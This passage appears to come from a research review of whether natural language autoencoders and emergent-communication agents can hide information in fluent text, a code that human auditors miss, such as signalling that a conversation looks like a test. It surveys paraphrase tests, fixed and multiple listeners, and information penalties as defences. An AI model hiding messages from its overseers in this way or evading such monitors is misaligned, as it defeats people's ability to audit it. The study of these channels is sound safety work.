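The paraphrase test did show some signs of a convention. About 5% of the rewrites changed the reconstruction by more than 25%, and a person reading them couldn't tell which ones. For the same amount of rewording, the outside model's words also damaged the reconstruction more than the verbalizer's own alternatives did, by 7.3 percentage points (*p* = 0.041). Denamganaï tested only one released system, and the rewording model came from the same Qwen2.5 family, so habits the two models shared from pretraining could have survived the rewording.

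Denamganaï recounts a different test, by Audrey Anurin, that comes closer to using an outside receiver, which the translation experiments lacked. Anurin gave one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions were still usable, but the loss was equivalent to undoing roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from joint training. Private conventions or differences in how the two models represent the same text could each account for some of that loss.

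Together, these results are good evidence that the exact wording doesn't carry most of the reconstruction. They say much less about a small code. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. If the variance were spread evenly among them, a code that conveyed one number perfectly would raise the fraction of variance explained by 1/3,584, or about 0.03 percentage points. No one would notice that change in a paraphrase test, yet one number could be enough to indicate whether a conversation resembles a test. (Real activations spread their variance unevenly, so some directions would be easier to notice than others.)

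### When a paraphrase preserves the code

Paraphrasing also can't remove a code that uses the meaning of the text instead of its wording. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, built something close to such a code. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm-start texts. One verbalizer learned to write plausible descriptions and another implausible ones, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs.

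Denamganaï reports that, after joint training, the plausible version explained 70% of the variance and the implausible version 68%. A language model acting as judge found only 7.6% of the plausible version's claims plausible, and 0.7% of the implausible version's. Zhang and Turner avoid calling the implausible claims false, because they can't rule out that a strange description is true of the model's computation.

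This is very close to Lee and colleagues' invented example, in which an agent writes "democracy is a political system" to report two elephants and a lion. The reconstructor recovered about two thirds of the variance from text whose ordinary meaning had almost nothing to do with the input, so most of that information must be payload. Judging from how the rewording tests work, they could easily miss this kind of channel, because a faithful paraphrase of a text about dogs is still about dogs. A KL penalty wouldn't help either, since it would keep the verbalizer close to the implausible style it started with.

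The experimenters created this mismatch deliberately, so it doesn't show that an ordinary warm start leads to one. It does show that a good reconstruction score is compatible with one. Joint training also did little to favor plausible text. The share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% in the ordinary system and rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the other. (The low figures for the ordinary system may partly reflect a strict judge, and Denamganaï notes that the validity of using one is an open question.)

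### Why false descriptions can identify an activation

Fluent false text is the best documented of the three failures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat during training. The descriptions usually got the broad theme right but often got details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned.

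Such errors can still help the reconstructor. The developers deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one, so the training does reward truth to some extent. But deleting a false claim on a related subject raised the error more than deleting a false claim on an unrelated one. Naming the wrong source from the right dynasty presumably moves the reconstruction toward Korean history, even though it misinforms the reader. The differences were noisy, so the change in reconstruction error is a poor test of whether any single claim is true.

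A description can therefore identify an activation without explaining it correctly. Chalnev (2026) tested identification in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which presents an independently developed version of the system. For each of 1,000 activations, Chalnev generated a description of up to 128 tokens, rebuilt a vector from it and looked for the closest original. This was the correct one 95.7% of the time. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no facts are enough to pick one item out of 1,024, so a description that gives the topic, the format and a few recent words could identify an activation while leaving out what the model was computing. Chalnev wrote that the test "mostly confirms that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good."

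Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the raw activations. On six yes-or-no tasks, the probes did better than a language model that was given the descriptions. The probes had the advantage of being trained on the exact question, whereas the verbalizer writes its description without being given the question. The comparison still shows that the activations contained information that the language model didn't get from the descriptions.

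Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a philosophical argument without new experiments. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to recover the vector, but not that the description is correct. They contrast reconstruction with intervention, in which researchers change an internal state and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The warm start and the KL penalty keep the text fluent, but neither tests whether it is true.

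Denamganaï's main experiment measured how well a description can identify an activation while making a false claim. A description's score was based on how close the reconstructor's output came to the real activation. Original descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When one claim was changed to something absent from the conversation, the original outscored the altered version only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". Altered descriptions identified the correct activation out of 40 at a rate of 94.9%, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

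The 60.2% figure comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%. Its interpretation also depends on the original descriptions being true, which the other evidence makes doubtful. If half of the altered claims were already false, and replacing one false claim with another made no difference on average, the win rate on claims that were originally true would be (0.602 − 0.25) / 0.5, or about 70%. The reconstructor would then be better at distinguishing true claims from false ones than the 60.2% figure indicates, but the descriptions would contain more false claims than assumed.

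### Which words carry the reconstruction

Small changes, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright", have little effect on the reconstruction because it depends on many words at once. In Denamganaï's tests, changing one token moved the reconstructed vector by an average of 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Extrapolating from larger edits, Denamganaï estimated that about 62 tokens would have to change to move the vector by as much as the existing error. Changing a claim that is very important to an auditor can therefore have almost no effect on the reward.

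Quotations can contribute much more. Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbalizer for the model Qwen3-8B that received activations from 12 consecutive positions in a text and described the last one. The longest run of text copied into its descriptions averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. They then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full system. Copying the end of the text could therefore supply most of the information the reconstructor uses.

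An auditor who already has the transcript learns nothing about the model's internal state from a sentence copied out of it, even though the sentence is true and hides nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw some verbatim quotation, but it didn't dominate their descriptions. Their limit of under 500 tokens kept the verbalizer from copying the longer inputs in full. Bazzani and Mossing say copying doesn't seem to be a major problem so far, since the version that quoted more did about as well on most of their tests.

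Rewarding accuracy can produce another kind of uninformative text. When Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to penalise false claims throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer of them, but mainly by becoming vague. For an input that mentioned Cornell gift cards and a Korean language programme, the ordinary verbalizer gave the setting as UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy described a "likely university setting".

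Applying the accuracy reward only in the last 50 training iterations worked better. It substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims and made the text only slightly vaguer, from 3.2 to 3.6 on a judge's scale. The verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers added to the activations, but the other tests showed no meaningful decline.

### Whether better reconstruction teaches the reader more

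Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether readers could use the descriptions to recover known facts about an input or predict a model's behaviour. Scores on these tests generally rose with the variance explained, though some gains were small. On a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar rise early in training, followed by a split. They averaged the results of 12 training runs, each with 500 iterations. Every evaluation improved greatly in the first 100, and the reconstruction reward continued to improve after that. What a reader could learn did not always improve with it:

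| What the reader tries to find | Trend after iteration 100 |
|---|---|
| A plausible method the model used to solve a maths problem | Fell |
| The period in which a book was written | Fell |
| The age group of a blog's author | Flat |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Flat |
| A secret word the model had learned to conceal | Rose for most of training |
| A concept the researchers had added to the activation | Rose for most of training |

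They suggest that where results stayed flat, the activations may not contain the relevant information, or the descriptions may already convey what little there is. The declines are more worrying. The text has limited space, so it may leave out a maths method that adds little to the reconstruction in favour of details that add more. According to Denamganaï, Anurin similarly found that the variance explained rose during joint training, but the descriptions became no better, and sometimes worse, at revealing behaviours that researchers had trained into a model.

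A reader can still learn a lot from the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group or native language, or a book's period, using 32 versions of the question. With almost every version, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The descriptions revealed, in plain English, information the model failed to report when asked directly.

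In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a result that copying the input can't explain. They used models trained to conceal one of three words, "moon", "ship" or "snow". The prompts contained none of these words and were identical for all three versions of each model. At the shared positions, 12% to 25% of the descriptions named the correct secret, while at most 2.8% named one of the other two. The verbalizers had never been trained on these versions, so the difference had to come from the activations.

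The descriptions also change with the activations in a way that fits ordinary word meanings. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) combines activations according to analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", it adds the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracts the one for "man". Across four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the word that completed the analogy, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. A verbalizer that used English words as arbitrary symbols would be unlikely to do this.

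Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the opposite direction, whether changing the text would change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but it indicates that the reconstructor processed "mouse" according to its ordinary meaning.

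The researchers could also check one audit finding against the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language long before the model wrote in it, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

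Claims about whether a model has recognised a test are harder to check. The developers found that descriptions mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for ordinary use, and that making the tests more realistic reduced these mentions. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way, so these results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. They also criticise Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for presenting the system as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. The technical paper is more cautious, advising auditors to look for recurring themes, distrust individual details and use the descriptions to form hypotheses to test by other methods.

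## Why the listener's training matters as much as the anchor

The KL penalty on a natural language autoencoder applies to the verbalizer, and nothing makes the reconstructor interpret the text as a person would. In the older systems, too, all five anchors act on what the sender writes, so the receiver can read more into a message than a person would. Supervised self-play is a partial exception because developers can also train the receiver on human captions, but the receiver can still learn a private code alongside English.

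A hidden code works only if the sender uses it and the receiver responds to it. If the sender writes "is sitting" for pictures with a dog, but the receiver responds the same way with or without that phrase, the code doesn't increase their reward and training doesn't reinforce it. Developers can therefore discourage hidden messages by changing how the receiver learns. However, the wording may still indicate whether the picture has a dog, and a later reader could learn to use it.

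### Two parts of the game's loss

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, separated the part of the game's loss that depends only on the sender from the part that also depends on the receiver. In their main game, the receiver reads a message *m* and gives each possible observation *o* a probability ρ(*o*|*m*). The loss is the average of −log ρ(*o*|*m*) for the correct observation. For any sender there is a best possible receiver, ρ\*, which uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each observation is given the message. The loss then splits exactly in two:

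L = H(O | M) + E[KL(ρ\*(*o*|*m*) || ρ(*o*|*m*))]

The information loss, H(O | M), is the uncertainty that remains even for the best receiver. The other term, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the actual receiver is from the best one. Training the receiver can reduce only the co-adaptation loss, while training the sender can reduce both.

Suppose the game is to say whether a picture contains a dog, and half of the pictures do. With the signalling sender, the information loss is zero. A joint receiver that has learned the code has no co-adaptation loss either, but a person who thinks a dog is equally likely after either caption has a co-adaptation loss of one bit. With the honest sender, that person has an information loss of one bit and no co-adaptation loss. The person's total loss is one bit in both cases, so you can't detect the code from their performance alone.

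Information loss is the same for everyone who reads the same messages, so any difference between a person's loss and a joint receiver's loss is entirely co-adaptation loss. The listener gap measures the same difference more roughly, in points of accuracy.

Rita and colleagues used a probe listener to measure information loss and co-adaptation loss separately. They froze a trained sender and receiver, then trained the probe, a new receiver, from scratch on the sender's messages until it stopped improving. They used the probe's loss as their estimate of the information loss, and counted any extra loss in the original receiver as co-adaptation loss.

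Their agents invented a code for objects with six attributes, each with ten possible values, and trained on 4,000 of the million possible objects. The information loss soon approached zero on both the training objects and new ones. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but grew on new ones, so the agents had adapted to each other in ways that worked only for objects they had seen.

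Changing the receiver's training largely fixed this. Rita and colleagues reset the receiver after every update to the sender and retrained it until its score on a separate set of objects stopped improving. A newly trained probe listener then got 95% of the attributes of new objects right, compared with 58% when the sender and receiver had trained together in the usual way. Because the probe was new in both cases, the improvement was in the sender's language, although the experimenters had changed only the receiver's training. Retraining a receiver so often takes a lot of compute, but restraints on its learning that took less compute reached 87%. Similar restraints on the sender helped less.

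These results are about generalisation, since the agents never used human language. Resetting the receiver stops it from slowly memorising a private meaning for each object, but the dog code is a single rule that a new receiver could learn quickly. Some pressure on the sender to suit the receiver also helps. When the experimenters removed the co-adaptation term from the sender's loss, generalisation fell by about 15 points.

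A tester could also use probes to check an anchored sender, training one to predict the payload from the sender's messages and another to predict it from human captions of the same pictures. If the messages were fluent and the first probe was much more accurate, the messages' wording would probably contain a code that ordinary English lacks. This check would work even if the joint receiver hadn't learned the code yet, but the tester would have to decide which payload to look for.

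### Rewards from a fixed listener

The simplest way to prevent co-adaptation is to stop training the listener. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions that a word-overlap rule had picked to distinguish the target, then froze it and used it only to reward new senders. The sender and listener could not jointly develop a convention like the one the researchers suspected behind "Mike has a hat", because nothing the sender did could change how the listener interpreted a message.

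The last two columns of the table compare each new sender with the same kind of sender trained with a joint listener.

| Sender trained with the fixed listener | Fixed listener | Human | Gap (points) | Change in fixed listener's accuracy (points) | Change in human accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on reward, KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.75 | +6 | +4 | +6 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | +12 | +9 | −3 |
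| Product-of-experts reranker, caption weight 0 | 0.93 | 0.86 | +7 | +12 | +5 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.88 | 0.87 | +1 | +4 | +1 |

People did better with three of the four senders, although no single change in human accuracy is clearly larger than sampling error if each score again comes from 400 judgements. For the fourth, the multi-task sender, training against the fixed listener raised that listener's accuracy by nine points without helping people at all, so the sender had learned something that worked specifically on that network.

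These gaps, like the joint listeners', probably understate the difference, because the fixed listener was five points worse than people on captions picked by the word-overlap rule. With the product-of-experts reranker, it was seven points better than people.

Lazaridou and colleagues didn't test what caused these gaps, but the way the sender trains suggests an explanation. A fixed listener only approximates a human reader, so some sentences will make it favour one image through errors that a person wouldn't make. The sender gets the same reward whether the listener chose correctly because of the sentence's meaning or because of such an error. Suppose that 20 candidate sentences all fit both images equally well, and that each has an independent 10% chance of making the listener pick the target by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the listener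 guessed in the remaining games, a reranker that had learned to recognise such sentences would win about 94% of the time, while a person reading the same messages would win half.

The senders that Wang and colleagues trained to describe coloured shapes are a severe case of this. Using several listeners helped, because a message then has to mislead most of them. If five listeners made independent errors at the 10% rate, only one sentence in 100,000 would mislead all five. But networks that learn from similar captions make many of the same errors, so the real protection would be weaker.

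If the listener is fixed, a channel that relies on its errors can't grow through mutual adjustment, and a tester can search for those errors without the listener changing. The effect on task success varies. Three of the four senders did at least as well with the fixed listener as their counterparts did with jointly trained ones, but the multi-task sender's success fell from 94% to 80%. Freezing the receiver would have reduced performance more in the translation game, where most of the improvement in German came from the receiver adapting to captions. Training the receiver on human captions before freezing it might recover some of that improvement.

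Freezing a current language model's weights may not be enough, because the model can also adapt to earlier messages in its context. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups of 24 language-model agents, each with a memory of only five interactions, came to agree on one of ten names. The agents chose from a list of names, so the experiment doesn't test anchored sentences, but it shows that a group can form a convention with little history.

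### Training with many partners

A developer who wants the receiver to keep learning can instead give each agent several partners. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, tried this with an answering bot that saw a picture and a questioning bot that saw only its caption. After each of ten questions and answers, both bots earned a reward if the questioning bot's estimate of the picture had improved. The bots first learned from human dialogues, and the game gradually replaced this supervision over ten passes through the data. The method therefore combined multiple partners with a form of supervised self-play in which the supervision was phased out.

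Agarwal and colleagues found that a single pair of bots drifted into ungrammatical dialogue, and that training one bot with three partners, one chosen at random for each batch, mostly prevented this. Sixty-one people ranked dialogues from four systems, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). For the relevance of the questions, the average rank was 1.97 for bots that had never played the game, 2.20 for one questioning bot with three answering bots, 2.24 for three questioning bots with one answering bot, and 3.57 for the single pair. There was no loss in how well the questioning bot could identify the picture. The researchers measured relevance, grammar and coherence, but not what the bots understood from a message that a person would miss.

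Pairing senders and receivers at random makes it harder to keep a code that differs from pair to pair. If one receiver takes "is sitting" to mean a dog and another takes it to mean no dog, a sender that can't tell them apart gains nothing by signalling. But both receivers learn from the same sender, so they can come to agree on one meaning.

Studies of larger groups suggest that they do. The language-model agents also reached agreement in groups of 200. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), three agents learned to coordinate with a set of signals. The rate at which they succeeded despite the receiver missing the sender's intent fell from 0.44 to 0.06 during training, and by the end they used the signals in almost the same way. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues trained populations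 to invent words for images and found that the more widely agents shared a language, the easier it was to learn. A hidden code shared by a whole population might therefore be easy for a new receiver to learn.

Evidence that larger populations help is mixed. *On The Plurality of Graphs* (2020) describes populations as limiting habits specific to one pair, while *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) found that simply enlarging the community doesn't consistently improve the language.

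In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) ran a more demanding test, in which agents had to communicate with strangers from groups that had trained separately. The sender drew a picture with a few strokes and the receiver chose among ten images. For handwritten digits, success with strangers rose from 23% when each agent had trained only with itself to 90% when it came from a group of 256. For small photographs, it rose from 16% to 46% in groups of 64. Kim stopped training each group once its own members reached 95% on digits or 60% on photographs, so success within the group didn't fall as success with strangers rose. Total training grew roughly in proportion to group size, which would take a lot of compute with large language models.

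Success with unfamiliar partners improved much less when one sender had many receivers or one receiver had many senders, the arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues used. Kim suggests that the other agents adapt to the single agent's quirks. Even in the largest groups, the drawings remained highly abstract to the human eye, so people may be unable to read messages that unfamiliar networks can.

Drawings can also resemble what they represent, whereas the dog code is arbitrary. One group could use "is sitting" for dogs while another used it for pictures without dogs. A receiver that applied its own group's code to a stranger's captions would then get every answer wrong. Testing with strangers could therefore expose an arbitrary code that remained after adding partners to one group. This test would work less well if every group started from the same language model, because they might all settle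 on the same code.

### Penalising the payload directly

A fixed listener and a varied set of partners both leave open what a future receiver could learn. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, addressed this by penalising the information itself. Their agent, Alice, knows which of two goals earns the reward, and an observer, Bob, has to infer it from her moves. To make Alice hide the goal, they subtract a multiple of this quantity from her reward:

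I(A; G | S) = E[KL(π(*a*|*s*,*g*) || π(*a*|*s*))]

A is her action, G is the goal and S is her position. The second distribution, π(*a*|*s*), is her average behaviour over both goals. If we replace the action with a message, the goal with a payload and the position with the overt content, we get the payload rate, I(Z; M | X).

An ordinary KL penalty penalizes visible drift, but this one lets the sender adopt new vocabulary without penalty if its choice of words doesn't depend on the payload. Keeping the messages in English therefore requires a separate anchor. If the payload rate reaches zero, a reader who knows the overt content can't learn anything more about the payload from the wording.

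Strouse and colleagues froze Alice after training and then trained new Bobs to watch her, so each Bob had a full opportunity to learn her habits. In a five-by-five grid with goals in the two top corners, Alice learned to go straight up for as long as she could before turning. This didn't lengthen her route, but Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal than when Alice had been trained to reveal it.

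In another game, Alice could take the key to one door, which gave away her goal, or go further for a master key that opened both. With the penalty, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. Bob then reached the goal first or tied with her in much less than half of the games, compared with almost all of them without the penalty. The method can therefore lower task success, and it doesn't always find the strategy that hides the goal. A large enough reward for signalling could also outweigh the penalty, as with any finite penalty.

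The main difficulty in applying this to messages is that developers have to name the payload in advance. If the penalty covers only information about dogs, the sender can signal cats without penalty. Penalising information about dogs and cats separately isn't enough. Suppose each appears in half of the pictures, independently of the other, and the sender writes "is sitting" when exactly one of them is present. The wording then carries no information about dogs alone or cats alone, so both penalties are zero, but it carries a full bit about the two together. The developers would have to treat the combination as a single payload with four values, and the number of values doubles with each further yes-or-no property.

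They would also need to know how likely the sender would have been to write the same caption if the dog had been absent. In a grid game, a program can switch the goal and recalculate Alice's probabilities. For a photograph, someone has to make an otherwise identical version without the dog. Strouse and colleagues tested the penalty only in small grids with a few possible actions, without language or an anchor. They suggest estimating the penalty from samples when there are too many actions to sum over, as there would be with sentences.
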